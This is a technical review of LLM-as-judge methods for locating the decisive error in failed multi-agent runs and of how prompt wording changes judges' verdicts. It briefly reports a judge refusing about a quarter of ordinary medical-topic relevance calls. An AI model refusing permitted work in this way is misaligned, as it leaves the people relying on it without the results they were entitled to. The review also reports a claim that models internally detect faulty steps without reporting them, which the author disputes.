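Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if replacing it with a correct action changes Z from 1 to 0. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. Under the exact definition in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a decisive mistake therefore has a credit of 0 − 1 = −1 relative to the correct action.

After the replacement, the exact definition of credit uses the same rules for both continuations, whereas Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, their definition makes an early slip decisive even if the agents had recovered from it, because correcting all the later actions would also remove the error that caused the failure.

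Three experts labelled the logs by reading them and, where necessary, visiting the websites that the agents had used. They were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their cases and discussed each of these until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

The annotators' written guidelines were looser than the formal definition. They had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then a step by that agent, and could allow for "some subjectivity". If one agent makes a small but decisive error at step 2 and another makes a worse one at step 5, the formal definition selects step 2, but an annotator following the guidelines could choose step 5. A judge can therefore disagree with a label and still be correct under the formal definition.

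### Three ways of asking about one log

Suppose four agents have to work out how many years separate the openings of two bridges. The right answer is 32.

| Step | Agent | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the years in which the bridges opened |
| 2 | Searcher | Finds "East Bridge: begun 1921, opened 1926. West Bridge: opened 1958." |
| 3 | Searcher | Reports 1921 and 1958 |
| 4 | Calculator | Subtracts and gets 37 |
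| 5 | Checker | Confirms the subtraction |
| 6 | Planner | Answers 37 |

Step 3 is the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of asking a judge to find it.

When the judge receives the question and the whole six-step log at once, it names an agent, a step and a reason in a single reply. The correct answer is "Searcher, step 3".

When the judge checks one step at a time, it first receives step 1 and is asked whether the latest action contains an error. After a "no", it receives steps 1 and 2, and after another "no", steps 1 to 3. A "yes" then ends the search at step 3, so the judge never receives the wrong answer in step 6. If it had called the Planner's request an error in the first call, the search would have ended at step 1.

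In a binary search, the judge receives all six steps and chooses the half it thinks contains the error. If it chooses steps 1 to 3, it receives only those and chooses between steps 1 to 2 and step 3, continuing until one step remains. If the first choice is wrong, the later choices can't find the error because the judge no longer sees the step that contains it.

These protocol changes are larger than rewordings because they change both the information the judge receives and the question it answers. The judge must look for the responsible agent's first mistake under the whole-log prompt, any error that "could hinder the problem-solving process" under the step-by-step prompt, and the most critical mistake under the binary search prompt. A difference in accuracy between protocols may come from any of these changes.

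Wording could matter most in the step-by-step protocol because every call is a chance to stop too early. Suppose the judge recognizes the decisive error 80 per cent of the time but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless steps before it. It would correctly identify an error at step 3 in 65 per cent of logs (0.9² × 0.8), but one at step 30 in only 4 per cent. If another wording halved the false alarm rate, the figure for step 30 would rise to 18 per cent. The prompt includes the sentence "Please avoid being overly critical in your evaluation", which could reduce false alarms in this way.

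The published description of binary search is also inconsistent. In the algorithm, the judge receives only the earlier half of the current range and decides whether it contains an error, whereas in the prompt it receives the whole range and chooses a half. A judge following the algorithm would have to assess steps 1 to 3 without the final answer.

### What GPT-4o achieved in 2025

The main results come from GPT-4o and are now mostly of historical interest. The table shows percentage accuracy when the prompt included the correct answer to the agents' task.

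| Measure | Whole log | One step at a time | Binary search | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, algorithm-generated | 54.3 | 35.2 | 44.1 | 29.1 |
| Step, algorithm-generated | 12.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 | 19.1 |
| Agent, hand-crafted | 55.2 | 34.5 | 51.7 | 12.0 |
| Step, hand-crafted | 5.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.2 |

Showing the judge the whole log gave the best accuracy for agents and the worst for steps. On the algorithm-generated systems, its step accuracy was worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the full context to compare agents but has trouble finding one detail in a long text. Step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs differed too little to rank the methods, at about 3, 4 and 4 correct answers out of 58. When the judge wasn't given the correct answer, binary search overtook the step-by-step protocol in step accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs, by 16.6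 to 15.3 per cent.

The best protocol also depends on how close a prediction has to be to count as correct. The next table gives step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs, averaged over prompts with and without the correct answer.

| Allowed distance | Whole log | One step at a time | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 4.4 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 step | 12.1 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| 2 steps | 19.8 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
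| 3 steps | 30.2 | 18.1 | 22.4 |
| 5 steps | 43.1 | 33.6 | 36.2 |

A developer debugging a system may only need to know roughly where the failure began, but assigning rewards requires the exact step, because a penalty applied one step away falls on a different action, and perhaps a different agent.

The ordering of the protocols mostly held when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with other GPT, Llama and Qwen models, though they tested these models only on the hand-crafted logs.

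Two of their other experiments come closer to testing the prompt itself. When they stopped asking the judge for reasons, agent accuracy with the whole log fell by 7.4 per cent on the algorithm-generated systems, and step accuracy with the step-by-step protocol fell by 4.4 per cent. Removing that request changes the form of the answer as well as the wording of the prompt. They also reworded the prompt slightly for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, because the original had been flagged under the company's usage policy. With the whole log, o1 found the right agent less often than GPT-4o (41.4 against 54.3 per cent) but the exact step more often (10.3 against 4.4 per cent). Both the model and the wording changed, so their effects can't be separated.

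### Newer judges and DeFA

In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran the three protocols on all 184 logs with recent models, always choosing the most likely next token. They compared the protocols with their own method, DeFA. The table gives exact step accuracy in per cent.

| Method | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 17.9 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| One step at a time | 27.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
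| Binary search | 31.5 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 48.9 | 50.0 |

Binary search now clearly outperforms the step-by-step protocol. With Qwen3.8-Max, it also found the right agent slightly more often than the whole-log protocol did.

If predictions one step away from the correct step are also accepted, whole-log accuracy rises from between 15 and 18 per cent to between 46 and 47 per cent, about level with binary search. One possible cause is that the original whole-log prompt numbers the steps from zero but shows this only through an example. A judge that identifies the right entry but counts from one will be wrong by exactly one step. In the other two protocols, the program keeps track of the step number. Printing a number beside each entry in the whole log would be a simple way to test this explanation.

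DeFA makes 8.7 calls per log on average and chooses the decisive step only in the last one. It first links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used. In the bridge example, this would link step 2 to step 3, step 3 to step 4 and step 4 to the final answer. DeFA then collects suspicious steps and traces where their errors came from and what they affected. The last call uses the resulting map to make its choice. DeFA processes long logs one segment at a time, adding summaries of the rest.

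When Deng and colleagues removed the links from the final prompt but kept the same candidate steps and evidence, GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent. This change removes information, and their other comparisons remove whole components, so none of them measures the effect of wording. DeFA has more prompts than the simpler protocols, and each could be sensitive to wording. Accuracy remains low on long logs, at 17.2 per cent for those of 33 to 130 steps.

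Strong models can come close to DeFA with a simple prompt. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4 per cent on algorithm-generated logs and 35.7 per cent on hand-crafted ones, and Claude Opus 5 scored 50.8 and 35.7 per cent. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 logs, so one log changes the hand-crafted score by 3.6 points. Zheng, Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem, but none of the seven small open models they tested with the same protocol exceeded 11 per cent on the hand-crafted logs.

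### How far the ranking of protocols depends on the judge

The small models in the study by Zheng and colleagues reverse part of the 2025 ordering. On algorithm-generated logs, six of the seven found the exact step more often when given the whole log than when given one step at a time. But most of these scores are close to or below random guessing, so the reversal may mean little.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence by also testing the protocols on CORRECT-ERROR, a collection of 2,226 failed runs. Binary search was the best protocol for Qwen3.5-9B, at 59.9 per cent, but the worst for GPT-4o, at 9.7 per cent. The step-by-step protocol scored 31.2 per cent with Qwen3.5-9B and 44.5 per cent with GPT-4o. A team that chose its protocol by testing only one of these judges would have made a poor choice for the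 other.

They also added one line to the prompt stating the correct answer to the task. On CORRECT-ERROR, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy with the step-by-step protocol from 31.2 to 52.0 per cent but barely changed its accuracy with binary search. On the hand-crafted logs of Who&When, the same line lowered the step-by-step accuracy of another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 9.2 to 3.5 per cent. These results show that the benefit of an addition to the prompt depends on the judge and the protocol, but they are not wording effects either, because the line adds information.

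Some reported differences between protocols may be variation between repeated runs. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on the hand-crafted logs. The model averaged 18.4 per cent when given the whole log and 19.0 per cent when given one step at a time, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 3.7 points. The other two judges tested scored 11 to 14 points higher with one step at a time, well beyond the spread between runs.

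The same protocol on the same benchmark can give very different results in two papers. Who&When Pro is a later collection of runs into which researchers inserted errors, so the location of each error is known. When the judge is given the whole log, Deng and colleagues report 68 to 72 per cent accuracy on 300 of the text logs, while Jin and colleagues report 21 to 33 per cent on 1,251. The papers used different judges and samples. The counting problem could also contribute, because Deng and colleagues converted every prediction to the benchmark's own step numbers before scoring it. The gap is also much smaller for the step-by-step protocol (66 to 72 against 60 to 64 per cent).

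### Reading a model's internal states

Several recent methods find the decisive step without asking a language model any question. They pass the log through the model and use its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

SOAP, the method that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues propose, averages the hidden states over each step's tokens. From a separate set of failed logs, it finds the main directions in which these averages lie. Ordinary steps tend to have a large component along some of these directions and decisive errors a smaller one, so SOAP gives step t the score

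S(t) = 1 / (q(t) + ε)

where q(t) is the average squared component along a chosen group of directions and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Steps that follow from an error can look more abnormal than the error itself. SOAP corrects for this with the model's attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected score is S(t) + γB(t), where B(t) is an average of the scores of later steps, weighted by how strongly they attend to step t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose step 6 in the bridge log scores 2.5 and step 3 scores 2.0. If B for step 3 is 1.5 and γ is 0.6, step 3 rises to 2.9, while step 6 stays at 2.5 because no step follows it.

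ReCast, Jin and colleagues' method, trains a small network on hidden states from logs with labelled errors. Zheng and colleagues train a simpler classifier, a linear probe. They also test "grafting", which finds the parts of the model that attend most to the faulty step and strengthens their influence on the model's written answer. The table gives exact step accuracy on Who&When, in per cent.

| Method | Model that reads the log | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
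|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| SOAP | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.5 | 28.7 |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4 | 33.3 |
| Linear probe | Seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | 36.5 to 47.6 | 17.9 to 28.6 |
| Grafting | The same seven models | 22.2 to 38.1 | 10.7 to 28.6 |

When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-9B instead, its best results with the three protocols were 17.5 and 16.1 per cent. Reading a small model's states therefore works much better than asking it for a verdict, and about as well as asking a strong model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also avoids asking for a verdict, and scores each step by how much reinforcement learning has raised the probability of its words.

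Zheng and colleagues interpret the gap between the probe and the prompted model as evidence that models internally represent which step is faulty but don't report it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the probe learned from labelled examples. In the algorithm-generated logs, the decisive error occurs at the fourth step on average, and hidden states may encode each step's position. A probe could therefore learn where annotators usually find errors even if the model hasn't detected any.

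### What these methods still depend on

Reading hidden states removes the judge's question, the answer format and the parser, so none of these can change the result. It also removes most of the variation between calls, because the model doesn't sample an answer. Grafting is an exception because the model must still reply to a prompt.

The log itself is still a prompt, and SOAP's results may depend on how it is written. For SOAP, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues write each step as the agent's name in square brackets, a step number and the text, with a blank line between steps. If the log exceeds 8,192 tokens, they drop the oldest steps. A different separator or limit would change the hidden states and might change which step scores highest. Adding the correct answer at the start lowered SOAP's accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B on algorithm-generated logs from 47.6 to 43.4 per cent. If the log omits the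 fact that would explain the failure, SOAP can't recover it from the hidden states.

The choice of backbone model also matters. Jin and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The largest was best on Who&When, but on TraceElephant, another benchmark of failed runs, the smallest was best for one group of logs and the 9-billion-parameter model for the other. These methods need access to a model's internal states, so they cannot be used with models available only through a company's interface.

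ReCast and the probes still train on labelled errors. SOAP learns its directions without labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use labels on a fifth of the logs to choose its settings, including the layer, the group of directions and the number of earlier steps that can receive blame. Changing only that number, from one to all earlier steps, lowered SOAP's accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B on algorithm-generated logs from 47.6 to 40.2 per cent.

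Researchers could test SOAP's sensitivity to layout by writing the same logs in several layouts, keeping every other setting fixed, and counting how often the highest-scoring step changes. The test would be quick because one pass takes less than a second per log, and without sampled answers there would be little variation between calls to subtract.

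## How often rewording changes a judge's verdict, across 25 models and four tasks

The papers on failure attribution changed the protocol, the judge or the information in the prompt, but never the wording alone. The broadest test of wording comes from research on evaluation, where language models grade text written by other models or people. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judges the same questions in two wordings and counted how often the verdict changed.

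The judges assessed statements, summaries, search results and chatbot replies, and no agent learned from their verdicts, so applying the results to credit assignment is an inference. It is most reasonable where the judge assigning credit answers the same form of question. Motif's judge also chose between two texts, CALM's also answered true or false, and some process rewards are also scores on a short scale.

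### How JudgeSense measures a change of wording

The benchmark takes 880 items from existing datasets.

| Task | Material | Items | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | True and false statements | 250 | Yes or no |
| Coherence | Summaries | 250 | 1 to 5 |
| Relevance | Two passages for a search query about COVID-19 | 250 | A or B |
| Preference | Two chatbot replies to a question | 130 | A or B |

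Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote five prompts for each task and used two of them on each item. One pair for coherence begins like this:

- "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)."
- "How coherent is the following text? Score it 1-5"

The second prompt then defines the ends of the scale in the same way, and both limit the answer to a number. The judge receives each prompt twice. For relevance and preference, it also receives the two texts in both orders.

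The researchers then calculate two shares. Agreement between wordings is the share of items that get the same verdict under both prompts. Repeat agreement is the share that get the same verdict when the judge receives an identical prompt again, averaged over the two wordings. Their measure, ΔJSS (the change in the "Judge Sensitivity Score"), is the difference:

ΔJSS = agreement between wordings − repeat agreement

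When Llama 4 Scout scored 250 summaries for coherence, rewording the prompt changed about 89 of the scores, while repeating the same prompt changed only 6 or 7. The share of scores that stayed the same was 0.644 with rewording and 0.974 with repetition, a difference of −0.330.

### Why an inconsistent judge can look stable

Subtracting repeat agreement corrects for call variation, but it also makes the measured loss smaller for a judge that often contradicts itself. If pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings, the expected value of ΔJSS for one item is

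−½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Suppose a judge blames step 1 of a log in 80 per cent of calls under one wording and 50 per cent under another, and blames step 10 in the rest. ΔJSS is −½ × (0.3² + 0.3²) = −0.09. Suppose a second judge always gives the same verdict on a given log under the same wording, but the new wording moves its verdict from step 1 to step 10 on 30 per cent of logs. ΔJSS is then −0.30. The share of verdicts blaming step 1 falls by 30 percentage points in both cases, but the measured loss is more than three times as large for the consistent judge.

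For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a result when repeat agreement is below 0.90. This excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task with enough data, including six on coherence. How consistently a judge repeats its verdicts depends on the model. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), identical reruns changed about 3 per cent of verdicts for one judge and 6 to 8 per cent for another.

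The cut-off doesn't solve the problem for judges just above it. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest readable loss on coherence, 0.062, but its repeat agreement was only 0.902. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest, 0.332, and always gave the same score when given the same prompt again. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from variation in Gemini's scores across identical calls.

### Losses on the four tasks

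The formula never gives a positive value, and any difference between the two sets of probabilities makes it negative. Some loss is therefore unsurprising, and its size matters more. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, although they chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

| Task | Judges with readable results | Average ΔJSS | Standard error | Loss clearly above 0.02? |
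|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | 0.012 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | 0.010 | No |

The standard errors group judges by vendor, the company that trained them. Three sizes of Qwen3 share much of their training, so they don't count as three independent judges. When the researchers treated every judge as independent, all four losses were clearly above 0.02, but with the grouping, only the losses for coherence and factuality were clearly above it.

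Preference narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of about 0.08 after correction for running four tests. The printed value of 0.042 appears to be uncorrected. Whether factuality is significant depends on the threshold, and at 0.05 only coherence would be.

Much of coherence's larger loss comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That was still the largest of the four tasks, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most changes on the full scale were also only a single point. A change of that size would modestly alter the reward if a method uses the score directly as a process reward, but if the method converts scores to "good" or "bad", it would either have no effect or completely reverse the result.

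Two-answer tasks, by contrast, can hide a change in a judge's probabilities. A judge whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 still answers "yes" at temperature 0, the setting used for nearly all the judges. CPMI computes its labels from probabilities, so it would register that change.

Judges were also least accurate on coherence. The best judge matched the rounded average of three human ratings on 45 per cent of summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched on 35 per cent. On the other tasks, the best judges were right 89 to 96 per cent of the time. This fits the suggestion from the NetHack experiments that wording matters more when the right answer is unclear, though the wider scale used for coherence makes the comparison uncertain.

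A judge looking for the decisive step in a failed run has many possible answers to choose from, and accuracy is low, so this task may be more sensitive to wording than any of these four. Testing this on the 184 logs of Who&When would take 736 calls per judge, with two wordings and two calls per wording on each log.

### Differences between backbones

Changing the backbone model can affect a judge's sensitivity to rewording as much as changing the task. On coherence, the readable losses spanned 0.270 across models. For a typical judge, the gap between its most and least sensitive tasks was 0.146. The table gives seven of the coherence results.

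| Backbone | ΔJSS on coherence |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.332 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.330 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.272 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.206 |
| Magistral Small | −0.124 |
| Mistral Medium | −0.086 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.062 |

Sixteen judges had readable results on all four tasks, and 14 of them lost the most on coherence. The other two, Magistral Small and Mistral Medium, lost more on factuality (0.140 and 0.092), but by margins small enough to count as ties.

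The Qwen3 family allows a comparison of size between models that otherwise have much in common.

| Model | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.060 | Repeat agreement too low | −0.032 | Repeat agreement too low |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.042 | Repeat agreement too low | −0.004 | −0.050 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.044 | −0.272 | −0.036 | −0.027 |

Larger models didn't reliably lose less agreement when the prompt was reworded. On relevance, the largest model lost slightly more than the smallest, and the middle one lost almost nothing. But the comparison covers only three sizes, and two of them have no readable result on coherence, where wording has the largest effect. Size may still matter for repeat agreement, since only the largest model reached 0.90 on every task.

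The choice of judges limits what the comparison can show about the strongest models, because it includes no OpenAI models and Bellibatlu and colleagues dropped three flagship models as too expensive. The 25 judges come from eight vendors, and DeepSeek V4 Flash appears twice, through two different hosts. *Judge Reliability Harness*, another benchmark, tested four judges on subjects that included the behaviour of agents and also found none that was reliable throughout.

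ΔJSS also doesn't measure accuracy, so a judge that blamed step 1 of every log would have a loss of zero.

### The same judge inside an agent harness

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 both through direct calls and through an agent harness, which is software that runs an agent and manages its calls to a model. The harness sent the items in batches of 50 and did not let them set the temperature.

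| Task | Set-up | Agreement between wordings | Repeat agreement | ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Direct | 0.956 | 1.000 | −0.044 |
| Factuality | Harness | 0.900 | 0.910 | −0.010 |
| Coherence | Direct | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Coherence | Harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | −0.124 |
| Relevance | Direct | 0.930 | 0.990 | −0.058 |
| Relevance | Harness | 0.800 | 0.829 | −0.029 |
| Preference | Direct | 0.896 | 0.965 | −0.081 |
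| Preference | Harness | 0.869 | 0.881 | −0.012 |

The printed figures for relevance and preference do not always subtract exactly.

The measured losses were 40 to 86 per cent smaller in the harness, but the judge was also less consistent there. Two wordings produced different coherence scores for 44 per cent of summaries in the harness, compared with 21 per cent in direct calls. Repeat agreement fell even further, so the difference between repeat agreement and agreement across wordings shrank. In three of the four tasks, repeat agreement in the harness was below the 0.90 that the researchers require.

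The harness changed both the control of temperature and the number of items in each prompt, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Asking for 50 verdicts in one prompt is a protocol change, like judging a whole log at once instead of step by step, and could affect the answers at any temperature. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring stability in the set-up where the judge will run.

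### Why the authors withdrew the first version

The first version of JudgeSense reported results for nine judges, and later for 13. Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn its data. Two of its defects would be easy to repeat in a test of credit assignment.

The original pairwise tasks showed each pair of texts in only one order. All nine judges chose the first text, A, for every relevance item, and eight did so for every preference item. These judges had perfect stability scores because rewording the prompt never changed their answers. The researchers attributed the constant choice of A to position bias but acknowledged that the better text might often have come first.

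In the new version, which shows every pair in both orders, the median judge chose A about half the time on both tasks. A judge that always preferred the first position would have chosen A every time. The items and prompts also changed, but the result suggests that much of the problem came from the order of the texts in the original data.

The other defect was a prompt with reversed polarity. Four factuality prompts asked whether a response was accurate, but a fifth asked whether it contained errors, so "yes" had the opposite meaning. The scoring program compared only the words "yes" and "no", so a judge that answered both kinds of prompt correctly appeared to contradict itself. The apparent rate of changed verdicts was about 37 per cent for almost every judge. The researchers suspected the prompt because real sensitivity would differ between models.

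A credit assignment prompt could easily contain the same mistake. A "yes" to "Did this step help?" should get the opposite reward from a "yes" to "Did this step contribute to the failure?", so a parser written for one question would reward the wrong steps if used with the other.

Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new errors. In one draft, the program assigned prompts to items in a pattern that matched the alternation of true and false statements, so the choice of prompts revealed the answer. The researchers found this by checking how well simple rules that didn't depend on the text's meaning could score.

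Bellibatlu and colleagues have also dropped their original claim that the newest models are the least consistent. In an intermediate version with three Anthropic judges, they concluded that the task matters more than the judge, but they withdrew that conclusion too after testing a wider range of models.

### Whether the two wordings ask the same question

The remaining weakness is that no human or model independently rated whether the prompts in the new benchmark's 40 pairs are equivalent, whereas two annotators had approved every pair in the original benchmark. A program confirmed that both prompts in a pair request the same set of answers, name the same quality and have the same polarity. It could not tell whether a reader would understand them as the same question, so the researchers call equivalence an assumption.

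The five coherence prompts appear equivalent, since they all define the ends of the scale identically and ask for a single number. The preference prompts are less clearly equivalent. They ask which reply is "better", "of higher quality" or "stronger", and a reply can make the stronger argument without being the better answer overall. Two of the relevance prompts omit the instruction to reply with a letter only, which could produce longer replies that the parser can't read. The largest loss is therefore on coherence, the task whose prompts are easiest to accept as equivalent.

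*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) takes a stricter view, limiting tests of a prompt's stability to typos, line breaks and synonyms. It treats a fully rewritten sentence as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. On that view, ΔJSS compares two instruments. There is still a practical problem if researchers regard the two prompts as interchangeable, because their choice of prompt changes the verdicts.

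Several smaller tests changed more than the wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared two prompts on ten questions with two judges, repeating each call 20 times. The majority verdict differed between prompts in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs, but only one prompt asked for step-by-step evaluation.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports a smaller effect. One judge kept 92 per cent of its 300 verdicts when a new prompt changed the output format and asked for reasoning first. Different judges agreed with one another on 77 to 90 per cent of verdicts. The comparison had no rerun of the original prompt, so variation between runs of the same prompt may explain some of the 24 changed verdicts.

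*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) is closer to credit assignment because its judges assess how agents use tools. For one pairing of judge and agent model, changing the prompt's structure moved the alignment score by more than 5 percentage points, while changing the sampling temperature moved it by at most 0.6 points. A second pairing showed that the size and direction of the effect can change with the models.

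### Whether the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua and colleagues attribute much of the reported prompt sensitivity to rigid marking, and they have further evidence that language models mark answers consistently. On one science benchmark, they ranked four open models under each of 12 prompt templates. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.30 with rigid marking and 0.92 when a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked the answers. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini changed each tested model's average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

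These results don't contradict the losses in JudgeSense, because the two projects reworded different prompts. Hua and colleagues reworded the question given to the model being tested but kept a single marking prompt for each benchmark, so they did not test whether rewording the marking prompt would change the marks. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between answering a question and judging an answer. A judge picks a label from a short list, so a right answer is less likely to be worded unexpectedly.

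Rigid parsing can still inflate ΔJSS, because an unreadable reply counts as disagreement. On relevance, the parser could not read 33 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies under one set of prompts and 12 per cent under the other. Failures at those rates could produce the model's entire loss of 0.158 even if its verdicts never changed. The model also refused about a quarter of the relevance calls, perhaps because the texts were medical. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refusals out of the score, and they do not interpret this result because the model's repeat agreement was only 0.789.

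The parser probably doesn't explain the largest losses on coherence. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332 despite a repeat agreement of 1.000. That score means every reply was readable, if unreadable replies also count as disagreement when a prompt is repeated, as the figures for Claude Sonnet suggest.

A judge's overall score can stay almost the same even when many of its verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. Rerunning the default instructions moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2 per cent of prompts. Instructions that put accuracy first changed outcomes on a further 6.7 per cent of prompts and barely moved the overall score. Instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other requirements had the largest effect, changing outcomes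 on a further 28.2 per cent of prompts but lowering the overall score by only 4.09 points.

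## Separating the effect of wording from random variation between calls

JudgeSense separated the wording effect from call variation by sending each prompt twice and subtracting repeat agreement. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to many wordings at once and also measures the effect of the order in which a judge receives two answers. The preprint covers six judges and over a million verdicts on three benchmarks of paired answers. LLMBar tests how well a judge recognizes answers that follow instructions, JudgeBench tests whether it recognizes correct answers, and RewardBench 2 covers areas such as facts and mathematics. In one of the main results, a lower temperature made two judges more repeatable but also more dependent on wording.

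### Two judges that each choose A half the time

Suppose two judges compare answers A and B, and each chooses A in half of all calls. The first chooses at random under every wording, while the second always chooses A under half of the wordings and always B under the other half.

One judge's verdicts may vary randomly between calls, while another's depend only on the wording of the prompt. Both can produce the same overall count of verdicts. Sending one prompt several times reveals the difference, because only the first judge's verdict changes.

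### The four parts of disagreement

Feng and colleagues start with total disagreement. This is the chance that two calls about the same pair of answers produce different verdicts when each call uses a randomly chosen wording and order. A verdict can be either answer, a tie or an invalid reply. They divide total disagreement into four parts:

- The prompt part measures how much the verdict probabilities differ between wordings, after averaging over both orders.
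- The order part measures how much they differ between the two orders, after averaging over all wordings.
- The interaction part measures how much the effect of order depends on the wording. For example, one wording may favour the answer shown first and another the answer shown second.
- Call variation is the chance that two calls with the same wording and order produce different verdicts.

For K wordings, the prompt part is

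U_prompt = (1/K) Σ ‖Pₖ − p̄‖²

where Pₖ lists the probability of each verdict under wording k, p̄ is the average of these lists, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences. For the judge that chooses at random, every Pₖ is (0.5, 0.5), so the prompt part is 0 and call variation is 0.5. For the other judge, every Pₖ is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the prompt part is 0.5 and call variation is 0. Total disagreement is 0.5 in both cases.

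The interaction part also matters to a team that shows every pair in only one order, because the effect of wording within a single order, averaged over the two orders, equals the prompt part plus the interaction part.

### Comparing only distinct calls

Researchers can't observe a judge's probabilities directly, so they send each wording R times in each order and count the verdicts. The simplest estimate puts the observed frequencies into the formula above. This estimate is too high on average because two wordings with identical probabilities still produce different frequencies by chance, and the formula counts that difference as an effect of wording.

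The error occurs because the simple estimate compares each call with itself. Suppose a judge that chooses between A and B at random gives the verdicts A, A, A and B in four calls. Squaring the frequencies and adding them gives an agreement rate of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. This figure includes four comparisons of a call with itself, which always match. Among the six pairs of distinct calls, three match, which gives 0.5, the true rate for this judge. Feng and colleagues' correction uses only distinct pairs and gives the right value on average with as few as two calls for each combination of item, wording and order.

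On average, the simple estimate exceeds the true prompt part by

(K − 1) U_call / (2KR)

where U_call is call variation. The excess grows with the judge's randomness and shrinks with the number of repeats. Adding wordings doesn't reduce it.

In their temperature experiment, Feng and colleagues used 40 items, 48 wordings and four calls for each combination. The factor (K − 1)/(2KR) was therefore 47/384, or about 0.122. The results for the judge Qwen3.6-27B were:

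| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Call variation | 0.35386 | 0.00569 |
| Excess, 0.122 × call variation | 0.0433 | 0.0007 |
| Corrected prompt part | 0.01125 | 0.05387 |
| Simple estimate (sum of the two rows above) | 0.0546 | 0.0546 |

The wording effect was almost five times as large at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, but the simple estimate of prompt sensitivity was about the same at both. About four fifths of that estimate at temperature 1 was noise from the limited number of calls, whereas nearly all of it at temperature 0 was a wording effect.

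The researchers also tested the correction on a case where the true effect was zero, by sending Qwen identical prompts under six different labels. With two calls per combination, the simple estimate was 0.0406 and the corrected one was −0.0053. Corrected estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance when the true effect is very small.

### How the correction changes the ranking of judges

Because the excess depends on variation between calls, the simple estimate can make a noisy judge appear sensitive to the prompt. Feng and colleagues compared Qwen with an older judge, Gemma-3-27B-IT, on 50 items, using six prompts and four calls per combination.

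| | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Call variation | 0.191 | 0.015 |
| Simple estimate | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| Corrected prompt part | 0.005 | 0.018 |

The correction reversed the ranking. The 95 per cent interval for the corrected difference excludes zero (−0.0207 to −0.0044), but a more cautious interval just includes it (−0.0256 to 0.0005). The six prompts differed only in headings and delimiters, so this comparison covers changes in format, not rewording.

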